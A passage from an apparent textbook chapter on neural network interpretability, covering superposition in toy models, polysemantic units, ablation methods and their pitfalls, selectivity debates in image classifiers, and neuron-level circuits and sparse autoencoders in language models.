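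Superposition therefore reduces the expected error if features rarely occur together. Suppose each colour is either absent or present at full strength, with probability q of being present, independently of the others. A network that stores only red and green, and always outputs q for blue, has an expected squared error of q(1 − q). The three-colour code has no error if at most one colour is present, an error of 0.5 if two are and an error of 3 if all three are. Its expected error is 1.5q² + 1.5q³, which is smaller than q(1 − q) whenever q is below one third. At q = 0.05, the three-colour code has about a twelfth of the two-colour network's error, and at q = 0.5 it has more than twice as much.

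The logits of a classifier don't pass through a ReLU, so interference stays in them. This does little harm if exactly one class is present, because the right logit only has to be the highest. Two ReLU units could represent ten classes as directions 10 degrees apart in a quarter circle. The right class would have a logit of 1 and its nearest neighbours would have logits of 0.985, and larger outgoing weights could widen the gap.

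### The toy models of 2022

The colour code was designed by hand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such codes. Their network squeezed n features through a smaller number of hidden units, m, and tried to recover them:

h = Wx, followed by output = relu(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and the model uses the same weights to reconstruct the feature. Each feature was zero most of the time and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The features also differed in importance, which is how much an error in each one counted.

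The network had five hidden units in which to store 20 features. When the features were nearly always active, it stored the five most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. As features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, beginning with less important ones. At first they formed pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. A version without the ReLU at the output never stored more than five features, however rare they were.

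Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between the benefit of storing another feature and the cost of interference. With two features and one hidden unit, they could calculate the error of each arrangement. As rarity and importance change, the best arrangement switches abruptly between ignoring a feature, overlapping it with the other one and giving it the unit to itself. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, features gathered into regular shapes such as tetrahedra, pentagons and triangles, the shape of the three-colour code. The researchers thought these shapes might be partly specific to their toy model.

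The hidden units in this network have no nonlinear function, so one can rotate all the directions together without changing any output, and it makes little sense to ask what a single unit represents. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer, which removes this freedom, using ten features and five hidden units. When features were common, units tended to be monosemantic, and as features became rarer, more units became polysemantic. Some networks had both kinds. The researchers trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the one with the lowest error, so these results describe the best solutions rather than typical ones. They also point out that this task does not need the hidden ReLU, and the trained networks bypassed it whenever possible. They therefore trained other networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which does need the ReLU, and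 found that networks could compute this in superposition as well.

Researchers have recently been working out how many features can be active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues consider a simpler goal, identifying which features are present, and use a slightly negative bias to remove small interference. If features switch on at random and their directions are spread out well enough, the network usually succeeds with up to about d/ln(n) active features, where d is the number of hidden units and n is the number of features. It can succeed for *every* combination of active features only if no more than about √d are active. For 10,000 units and 100,000 features, these limits are around 870 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

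How the features are read matters as much as the number of units. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes two features stored in opposite directions on one unit. As the features become rarer, reading them with a ReLU recovers almost all of their variation, while the best linear reading always misses half. A feature may therefore be present in a layer even if a linear test hardly detects it.

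### Why a polysemantic unit doesn't prove superposition

If a layer stores more features than it has units, some units must respond to several features. But a unit can also respond to several features when the layer has enough units to give each feature its own.

In the simplest case, given by Shi and colleagues, two features in two units can have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each unit responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere and nothing is lost. The review therefore defines superposition by the directions of the features, not by what single units respond to. The directions must overlap and still allow a single method to recover every feature accurately.

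Two features can also end up on one unit by chance. Lecomte et al. call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, and their earlier report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how it happens. The network resembles the first toy model, except that it has at least as many hidden units as features, only one feature is active at a time, and training penalises the sum of the absolute activations.

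At the start, every feature has a small random weight to every hidden unit. Training pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes all of them down by the same amount. Weights above a threshold therefore grow and the others shrink. The threshold rises during training until each feature has only one weight left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

Two features have their largest initial weight on the same one of m units with probability 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of them loses the unit. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, so nothing pushes the features apart and they end up sharing the unit. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of shared units is about

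n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared units in a layer of 256 units and four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments with layers between these sizes agreed well with the formula. The layer would need about 16,000 units, or 64 per feature, to bring the expected number of shared units down to one.

A commenter on the report objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together, and predicted that shared units would become much rarer, or vanish, if features did occur together. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters, but replied that most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together. The assumption holds exactly for the classes of an ordinary classifier, since each input has only one class. The larger obstacle to applying the result to shallow classifiers is that the shared units use positive activations for one feature and negative activations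 for the other, which ReLU and sigmoid hidden units can't do. Lecomte et al. found that noise in the units can also cause incidental polysemanticity. The earlier report suggests that two features could share a unit safely if other units showed which of them was present.

Some apparent mixtures of concepts come from how researchers label the inputs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a unit in a language model may seem to respond to several concepts only because one word has several meanings.

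### Same error, different units

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, showed that networks can do a task equally well with mostly monosemantic or mostly polysemantic units. They randomly mixed 512 features into 64 input numbers and trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units to recover the features. About eight features were active at a time. The features overlapped in the input, but the hidden layer had twice as many units as there were features.

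To measure how mixed a unit was, they switched on one feature at a time and divided the unit's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all 512 features. They called a unit monosemantic if the result was above 0.999.

Networks trained with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step, ended with the same error but very different units. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit, five had two, and the remaining four had nearly monosemantic units. At low rates, many units were polysemantic, most of which responded to the majority of the features. These units did more than resolve confusion between particular pairs of features, and the researchers could not work out what the most polysemantic networks were doing.

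The monosemantic units had negative biases, which keep a unit from activating when other features cause a little interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all the biases near −1 and let them rise slowly until the units began to activate. Networks trained this way had mostly monosemantic units at every learning rate, with about the same error as before. So whether a unit in these networks was polysemantic depended on the initialization and the learning rate, not on a shortage of units.

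Each of these networks still had a group of 65 polysemantic units, one more than the number of inputs. With 32 inputs the group had 33 units, and with 128 inputs it had 130. Together these units computed a linear function that adjusted the network's confidence in its outputs. They were polysemantic because of this role, which can be described only for the group as a whole.

Networks with more monosemantic units did slightly worse in layers of 256 to 512 units, which had at most one unit per feature, and slightly better in wider layers. When the task was to compute absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had clearly lower errors, but negative starting biases were no longer enough to produce them reliably. Monosemantic units nearly disappeared when features were frequent enough that about 128 were active at a time, twice the number of inputs, even though the hidden layer still had two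 units for every feature.

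## What happens to the output when a unit is removed?

To find out how much a trained network depends on a hidden unit, researchers often remove the unit and measure how the output changes, a method called ablation. They usually remove the unit by fixing its activation at a constant, such as zero, so that it no longer depends on the input.

### Skeletonization

In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, proposed trimming the least useful units from a trained network, partly to make its behaviour easier to understand. They defined the relevance of unit i as

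ρ_i = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

where E is the error on the training set. They argued that large outgoing weights don't make a unit relevant. If its activation hardly varies, for example, a bias could replace it.

Calculating relevance exactly takes a full pass through the training examples for every unit. To save time, Mozer and Smolensky treated each unit's activation as multiplied by a number α_i, which is 1 when the unit works normally and 0 when it is missing. They estimated relevance as −dE/dα_i at α_i = 1, which is how fast the error would grow as the unit began to fade out. One run of the usual training calculation gives this slope for all the units. The slope fluctuated a good deal, so they used a running average.

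The estimate assumes the error keeps growing at its initial rate until the unit is gone. This works badly with squared error, whose slope is close to zero for any example the network already gets almost exactly right. Relevance was therefore measured with the absolute difference between output and target.

In one test, the network had four on-or-off inputs, A to D. The correct output was "on" if A and B were both on, and also if all four inputs were off. One of the two hidden units learned the rule and the other learned the exception. Over 100 runs, the average estimated relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. Estimates based on squared error wrongly ranked the exception unit higher (0.033, against 0.029 for the rule unit), because the network learned the exception last and most of the remaining error was on that case. Removing the exception unit would leave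 a network that follows the rule and is right for 15 of the 16 inputs.

In another test, a network with one hidden unit sorted pictures of trains into eastbound and westbound using seven features. Either of two pairs of features was enough for the task, but the network used nearly all seven. Mozer and Smolensky repeatedly removed the least relevant input and retrained the network until only two inputs were left. In all 100 runs, the remaining inputs were one of the two sufficient pairs, whereas random removal would leave such a pair only 9.5% of the time. The trimmed network shows a rule that is sufficient for the task, but not the rule the original network followed, which relied on more features.

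### Which constant?

In a shallow classifier, fixing unit j at a constant a changes the logit of class k by v_kj(a − h_j), where h_j is the unit's original activation and v_kj is its weight to class k. This is the same as deleting the unit and adding v_kj a to the bias for class k. The choice of a can determine which class seems to depend on the unit.

In the example of thick and thin pens, the log-odds of A against B were 4h_1 − 4h_2 − 2, where h_1 measures the amount of ink and h_2 is 2 for a thick pen and 0 for a thin one. Here is what happens to the 50 As and 50 Bs when h_2 is constant:

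| Unit 2 | As correct | Bs correct | Accuracy | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 50 | 50 | 100% | 0.13 |
| Fixed at 0 | 50 | 30 | 80% | 1.26 |
| Fixed at 1, its mean | 30 | 30 | 60% | 0.85 |
| Fixed at 2 | 30 | 50 | 80% | 1.26 |

With the unit at 0, the network processes every image as if it were drawn with a thin pen, so it classifies the thick Bs as As. With the unit at 2, it classifies the thin As as Bs. Setting the unit to its mean, a value that no real image produces, causes both kinds of error. The mean gives the lowest accuracy of the three constants but also the lowest cross-entropy, because the wrong predictions are less confident. The measured effect of removing the unit therefore depends on both the constant and the performance measure.

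Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe two ways a replacement value can do damage. It deletes the information the unit carried about the input, and it may also "spoof" the rest of the network by supplying false information. All three constants in the table delete the same information, so the differences between their effects come from spoofing. Li and Janson recommend the constant that minimises the average loss, which is 1 in this example. On one task in GPT-2-small, a deep language model, a constant chosen this way increased the loss for the median component 11% as much as zero did and 33% as much as the mean did.

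A unit can be removed by fixing its output at zero or at its mean, and neither method always does less damage. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that fixing units in deep image classifiers at their means did more damage than fixing them at zero. This may be because zero is a typical output for many ReLU units, while the mean may not be. For example, a unit that outputs 10 for a tenth of the inputs and 0 for the rest has a mean of 1, which it never outputs.

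Shallow classifiers allow a simple remedy because their output biases can absorb any constant. In one experiment, *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) removes hidden units, then retunes the output bias and leaves the remaining hidden units unchanged.

### Duplicate units

Suppose a network decides whether a digit is a seven, and half of the test digits are sevens. Two identical hidden units, h_1 and h_2, each output 2 for a seven and 0 for any other digit, and the network computes the log-odds of "seven" as h_1 + h_2 − 1.

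| Units present | Log-odds for a seven | Log-odds for another digit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | −1 | 100% |
| Either one | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Neither | −1 | −1 | 50% |

Removing either unit alone causes no mistakes, but removing both makes the network misclassify every seven. Testing the units one at a time would therefore make both seem unimportant.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) measures such redundancy by taking the damage from removing both units and subtracting the damage from removing each one alone. A positive result indicates redundancy, and a negative one indicates that the units work only in combination. Here the result is 50 − 0 − 0 = 50 percentage points of accuracy. For the log-odds of a seven it is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, because the units' contributions add up in a shallow classifier. The redundancy appears only when the network turns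 its logits into a decision. Any two units that favour the same class can appear redundant, even if they aren't copies, when the network can still classify correctly without one of them but not without both.

### Removing units from digit classifiers

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed units one at a time from a small network that classified MNIST digits with 94.6% accuracy. It was not quite shallow, since it had 20 ReLU units in one hidden layer and ten in a second. They removed units from the first layer by setting all their incoming weights to zero. The network had no biases, so this fixed the activations at zero. The drops for five of the units, in percentage points, were:

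| Unit | Drop in overall accuracy | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each fall by over 80; 6 and 8 by about 30 |
| 3 | 25.4 | 5 *rises* by 5.7 |
| 20 | 14.6 | affects some 1s, 6s and 9s |
| 19 | 11.6 | affects mostly 1s |
| 6 | 1.4 | little effect |

Removing any one of four of the 20 units, including unit 6, hardly changed accuracy. Removing unit 12 lowered accuracy the most, and that unit served at least four digits. Unit 19 came closest to serving a single class. About 11% of the test digits are ones, so removing a unit that served only ones could not lower overall accuracy by much more than 11 points, even if the network then misclassified all of them. Measuring a unit's importance by overall accuracy therefore favours units that serve many classes.

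Meyes and colleagues also removed pairs of units and found many redundancies. For one pair, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes when both units were missing, but it classified those same sixes correctly when only one was missing.

They then trained 20 more networks to find out what predicts a unit's importance. Across all 400 first-layer units, removing a unit tended to do more damage if its incoming weights had moved further from their initial distribution during training. This predictor is crude because their statistical test mainly detects whether weights have become larger or smaller overall, so it can miss a change that only spreads them out. The test also doesn't account for which pixel each weight belongs to. The damage varied widely from unit to unit for ones and fours but was more even for twos, so ones and fours seem to depend on a few particular units, although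 this pattern differed between networks.

More recently, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, trained MNIST classifiers with a single hidden layer of 200 units and removed many combinations of those units. They scored each unit by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. If the units are switched on one at a time in random order, a unit's Shapley value is how much accuracy rises when its turn comes, averaged over many orders. In the example with duplicates, whichever unit comes first adds 50 points and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 25. If each were scored by removing it alone, both would score zero.

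In the networks trained with a penalty on large weights, removing the 40 highest-scoring units reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 had no effect. Without a penalty, the network still classified half of the digits correctly after losing its top 40 units, and it lost a little accuracy without the other 160. The penalty therefore made the network rely on fewer units, but it did not produce one unit per digit. In networks with 100 hidden units, the most important units under the stronger kind of penalty contributed to several digits. Without a penalty, some units improved accuracy on certain digits and reduced it on others, which fits the rise in accuracy on fives in the earlier study.

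Dixit and colleagues also found that the size of a unit's weights predicted its importance well in networks with a penalty. In networks without one, the correlation was close to zero for layers of up to about 50 units. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shannon observables* that properties of single units can be poor predictors because a unit's importance depends partly on what the other units in its layer already provide.

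One study trained digit classifiers with five hidden layers, three of which had only five units each. For each unit in those three layers, it measured how much information the unit carried about the digit that the rest of its layer did not. This measure predicted the damage from removing the unit well (rank correlation 0.72), while weight size and simple activation statistics mostly did not. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by between 2.8% and 16.9% on average, depending on the layer. When one random unit in the layer was left out at every training step, a mild form of dropout, the average drop was below 0.3%.

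### Are selective units more important?

The best-known dispute about ablation is over units that respond mainly to one class. Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's selectivity index with the rise in test error when that unit was removed. In an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 128 units, the rank correlation was only 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. In an 11-layer network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. The researchers suggested that selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them could give a misleading picture of how networks work.

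In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) objected to comparing units' selectivity and importance across a whole network, because this mixes layers. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST and on pictures of clothing. Units in the second layer were usually more selective than those in the first, but they were also more redundant, so removing them did less damage. Selective units can therefore look unimportant across the whole network even if they are the important ones within each layer, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

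When Amjad and colleagues removed units from one layer at a time, removing the most selective units generally harmed performance more than removing random ones. This held for ReLU networks but was less clear for sigmoid networks. They removed many units together to avoid the problem of duplicate units. They also used a different measure of selectivity, which is also high for a unit that indicates a class by being inactive.

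This reply is persuasive for small fully connected networks, and mixing layers is impossible in a shallow network. It doesn't explain the results for deep image networks, because Morcos and colleagues also analysed those networks layer by layer. In the CIFAR-10 network, the relationship was negative in the early layers and absent in the later ones.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) raised a different objection, that overall accuracy hides damage to particular classes. They studied deep networks, including AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. With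 365 classes, even that loss lowers the average by only 0.14 points.

For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. A unit's selectivity again predicted the loss of overall accuracy poorly, but it predicted the largest loss for any one class well. With only 200 test images per class, the largest of 365 changes in class accuracy will often be sizeable by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, each of which mixed many units. Accuracy on the worst-affected class fell less when these were removed, so chance alone does not explain the effect.

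The two results are compatible because selective units can matter a great deal for a few classes but very little for average performance. The results for beds also show that an important unit need not be a local code for one class, since the network relied on the same unit to classify both bedrooms and youth hostels.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, pointed out that removing a unit can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units, because the network being tested has already learned to rely on the missing unit. They therefore added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity index. All their networks were deep image classifiers.

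| Network and data | Change in average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | reduced 1.6 times | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | reduced about 3 times | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | reduced about 2.5 times | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | reduced about 20 times | fell by about 2 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | increased, strongest setting | fell to about 25% |

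A network can lower the index without changing what its units distinguish, for example by adding a constant to every activation. Leavitt and Morcos found that such shifts can't be the whole explanation. They compared activations using a method that ignores shifts and rotations, and the penalised networks still differed more from ordinary networks than from each other.

Their experiment is good evidence that deep image classifiers can work with much less selectivity than they normally learn. It doesn't contradict the finding about beds and bedrooms, because a network may rely on selective units that a differently trained network would not need. In shallow networks, the solution for modular addition already showed that some tasks don't require class-selective units.

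### Strong and weak activations

Researchers often describe a unit based on the few inputs that activate it most. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested how much of a unit's effect comes from those inputs. They set each unit of ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, to zero in turn and measured the change in accuracy and loss on every test image. They then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the unit.

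| Images included | Share of the unit's total effect | Share in the last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 85% |

A unit's strong activations each affect the output more than its weak ones, but most of its total effect comes from activations outside the top tenth. One unit responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so looking only at its top images would miss its response to the animals.

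Removing a unit by setting its activation to zero may exaggerate the share of ordinary inputs whose output changes. If the activation is usually around 1, setting it to zero changes the output for nearly every image, while setting it to its mean would have little effect on the output for most images.

### From damage to representation

Removing a unit doesn't necessarily worsen classification of the classes that activate it most often. In the pen example, setting unit 2 to zero worsens classification only for Bs, although the unit is active for more As than Bs.

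A lack of damage is also hard to interpret. In the shallow networks covered by the 2025 theorem, hundreds of units may respond to the same class and no other. Each is a perfect local code on the training data, but removing any one of them would hardly change the output. To test whether a network relies on local codes for a class, one would have to remove all the units that encode that class together and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of other units.

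Gutknecht and colleagues point out that when a unit is removed, the same information may survive in other units, but the trained weights may not be set up to use it. A drop in performance therefore doesn't prove that the removed unit was the only source of that information. If a second copy of a "seven" unit has outgoing weights of zero, removing the first copy ruins the network's performance on sevens, even though the hidden layer still identifies every seven.

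A unit's activations show what information is available from it, and ablation tests whether the network uses the unit. A claim that a unit represents a class for the network needs both kinds of evidence. In a shallow classifier, ablation also shows how often a unit's contribution is large enough to change the predicted class.

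## Do the findings carry over to large networks?

In a network with many hidden layers, most units affect the logits only through other units, so the exact formulas for a shallow classifier no longer apply. Suppose units h and g feed a unit r = relu(h + g − 1) in the next layer, and r has a weight of 1 to class A. Raising h from 0 to 1 then raises A's logit by 1 if g is 1, but leaves it unchanged if g is 0. In a shallow classifier, by contrast, a unit's effect on the log-odds never depends on the other units.

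In a large network, a unit's incoming weights are harder to interpret than in a shallow one, because beyond the first layer they connect it to other trained units instead of pixels. A unit in a middle layer may also represent an intermediate feature, such as "wheel" or "plural noun", that is not one of the classes.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, keep part of the structure of shallow networks. Each layer includes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which in its standard form is a network with one hidden layer. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that list (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

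The model computes the logits from the final state of the stream, and the classes are the tokens that could come next. Apart from a rescaling step, a hidden unit in an MLP therefore still contributes directly to every logit. It also affects the logits indirectly, through all the later layers that read the stream.

### A prediction about deep classifiers

In 2018, Gale and colleagues used their results from shallow networks to predict that local codes in a deep classifier would appear in the middle and higher layers. They expected none in the early layers, where members of a class still have little in common, and none in the layer just before a one-hot output.

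Two years later, members of the same group looked for such units in a version of AlexNet (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*). The network had five convolutional layers, two fully connected hidden layers (fc6 and fc7) and a one-hot output for 1,000 classes. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through it and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They examined 233 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7.

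None of these 5,210 units was a local code for a class. The prediction was therefore right about fc7 but wrong about the two layers before it. The study did not cover the first four layers, so it did not test the middle of the network.

Even the success for fc7 is doubtful support for the idea that a one-hot output suppresses local codes, because the unit closest to a local code was in fc7. At a cut-off high enough to exclude all other photographs, that unit picked out 8% of the monarch butterflies, and no other unit did better for any class.

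The theorem about shallow ReLU networks gives no reason to expect local codes in AlexNet either. It applies to networks trained until they fit all their training data, but AlexNet classified just over half of its training photographs correctly.

### How far the measures disagreed

Other measures made many of the same units look highly selective. In fc7, 1,487 units had a selectivity index above 0.9. Only 14 had a precision above 0.9, meaning that more than 90% of the 60 photographs that most strongly activated the unit belonged to one class. The table shows four units with almost the same index, and calculates precision from the top 100 photographs instead of 60.

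| Unit | Selectivity index | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| fc7, unit 255 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| fc6, unit 1199 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| fc7, unit 31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| fc6, unit 582 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

An index of 0.94 means that the unit's average activation for its preferred class is about 32 times its average for everything else. This is easier to reach than it sounds because most photographs don't activate a typical unit at all. The other 999 classes contain about a thousand times as many photographs as the preferred class, so they can still supply nearly all of the strongest activations. One unit in fc7 had an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the photographs that activated it most was orangutans.

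High precision among the images that most activate a unit can also be misleading, because those images may be a small share of the class. Of the 60 photographs that most activated unit 1199 in fc6, 59 showed monarch butterflies. Those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs the network classified correctly, and another 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

However, one of the study's measures, the proportion of photographs above a cut-off that belong to other classes, is too harsh. For another monarch unit, the researchers chose the cut-off that maximised the fraction of monarchs above it minus the fraction of other photographs above it. This difference was 0.91, so the unit carried a great deal of information about the class. They report that over 99% of the photographs above the cut-off were not monarchs, although a difference of 0.91 allows at most 98%. The figure is so high mainly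 because monarchs are rare. A cut-off that lets through just 1% of the other photographs admits about 7,200 of them, nearly six times the number of monarchs.

Gale and colleagues also showed volunteers synthetic images generated to activate a unit strongly. For 59.3% of the output units, at least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object, animal or place in the images. The same was true of only 4.3% of the units in conv5 and 3.1% of those in fc6. When volunteers did see one in the images for a hidden unit, it usually didn't match the class of the photograph that activated the unit most.

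The results were similar in two other deep classifiers, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. Earlier researchers had labelled some units in these networks "bus detectors" because the part of an image that activated the unit overlapped with the part that showed a bus. The required overlap was only 4%. In a test with 100,000 photographs, including 300 of buses, at least 40 of the 100 images that most activated each of these units did not show a bus.

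These results are strong evidence against local codes for classes in the layers tested, but weaker evidence about whether the units have clear meanings of some other kind. A unit that reliably detected orange-and-black patterns would still fail every test for "monarch". The researchers suggest that unit 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes.

### Learned directions instead of neurons

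In language models, the hidden units of the MLPs, usually called neurons, are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated features. Many researchers have therefore stopped treating the neuron as the unit of analysis and look for directions in the space of activations instead. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition, the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, remains a hypothesis for large models.

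The standard tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, which is itself a shallow network. Its input is a list of activations x from the language model, and it learns to reproduce x from a much larger hidden layer in which few units are active at once:

f_i = relu(e_i·x + b_i)

x̂ = c + Σ_i f_i d_i

Here x̂ is the reconstruction and c is a bias. Each hidden unit i, which researchers call a feature, has incoming weights e_i and a direction d_i. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, with each activation multiplied by the length of its d_i.

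*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied this method to the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, although about 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and to pictures of it. When the researchers fixed that feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

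They also compared features with neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled in a smaller autoencoder, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. They also had another language model explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then use the explanations to predict activations on new text. The predictions were considerably better for the features.

But the autoencoder only approximates the model, and its reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

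### Why single units may still be special

A mathematical reason to expect neurons to matter more than arbitrary directions is that the nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each hidden unit separately. Suppose two units have weighted sums of 1 and −1. The ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. So applying the ReLU along different axes computes a different function.

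Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. To a first approximation, the residual stream has no such basis. Rotating the stream and adjusting all the weights that read from it and write to it to match would leave the model's outputs unchanged. A single number in the stream or in an MLP's output therefore has no special status.

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether the activation function determines how activations line up. He trained small autoencoders on images, using an activation function that applied tanh along directions other than the neuron axes. One network had 24 units and 48 such directions. After training, the activations clustered around some of these directions, or their opposites, and not around the neuron axes. They showed no such clustering before training.

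This is good evidence that the activation function causes the alignment, since Bird chose the directions himself. It doesn't show that activations near an axis share one meaning. The shallow ReLU networks that stored more features than they had units also had a privileged basis, but many of their units were polysemantic.

### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons treated neurons unfairly because they used the MLP's output, which has no privileged basis, instead of the activations of its hidden units.

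They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model made by Meta with about 459,000 MLP neurons. The task was to choose the right form of a verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which calls for "have" and not "has". They measured performance as the logit of the correct form minus the logit of the wrong one. A circuit is a set of units that is supposed to account for the behaviour, and two measures test it. Both involve fixing units at their average activations. Here are some invented figures:

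| Units working normally | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| All | 4.5 |
| None | 0.5 |
| Only the circuit | 4.3 |
| All except the circuit | 0.7 |

Faithfulness is the share of the effect that remains when only the circuit works: (4.3 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5) = 0.95. Its ideal value is 1. Completeness is the share that remains when everything *except* the circuit works: (0.7 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5) = 0.05. Despite the name, its ideal value is 0.

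Redundancy makes both measures necessary. In the example with two identical "seven" units, a circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness of 1 if we measure accuracy and fix missing units at zero. But its completeness is also 1, because the other copy works equally well when the circuit is removed.

Arora and colleagues chose the neurons by scoring each one. The score was the change in the neuron's activation when the subject's grammatical number was switched, multiplied by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation. They calculated the gradient with certain nonlinear parts of the model held fixed. In a shallow classifier, the gradient is the difference between two outgoing weights, so the score would be the exact change in the unit's contribution to the log-odds. The method descends from contribution analysis.

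A circuit of about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position where it appears, was enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. With an older scoring method, neuron circuits were already about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the MLP's outputs, but still somewhat larger than those made from sparse autoencoder features. The new method removed that difference. In two of Google's Gemma 2 models, neuron circuits were also much smaller than MLP-output circuits, and their results were close to those of autoencoders.

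The task is easy, with four sentence templates and a choice between two forms of the same verb. Barez and colleagues write that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

### Few neurons, several meanings

That a few neurons suffice for a behaviour doesn't imply that each of them means one thing. Neurons in Llama can have positive or negative activations, and Arora and colleagues describe what activates some of the most important ones in their circuit for sentences like the one about secretaries:

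| Neuron | Positive activation | Negative activation |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 30, no. 11158 | English "it" | various Russian nouns and pronouns |
| Layer 30, no. 13476 | the end of phrases like "Chen and Sandino" | plural verbs and nouns in other languages |
| Layer 19, no. 12056 | Spanish and Portuguese plural forms of "to be able to" | plural subjects in English |

Most of these descriptions involve singular and plural, but none of the neurons is simply a "plural" unit. The test sentences contain no Russian or Portuguese, so the neurons' other meanings don't interfere. A circuit found on narrow data can therefore be small and accurate even if its neurons are polysemantic. The reverse also happens. In the shallow network that judged the size of patches, many units had a clear meaning, but no small group of them formed an accurate circuit.

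In a second experiment, the method selected 257 neurons for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of a group usually changed the answer as expected. Rescaling one "say a capital" neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. But the groups cover only 9% of the selected neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

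In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. They found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, with similar incoming and outgoing weights. In the late layers of Gemma models, these copies made up 6% to 37% of features, depending on model size, but 58% to 83% of feature activations. They were rare in early layers.

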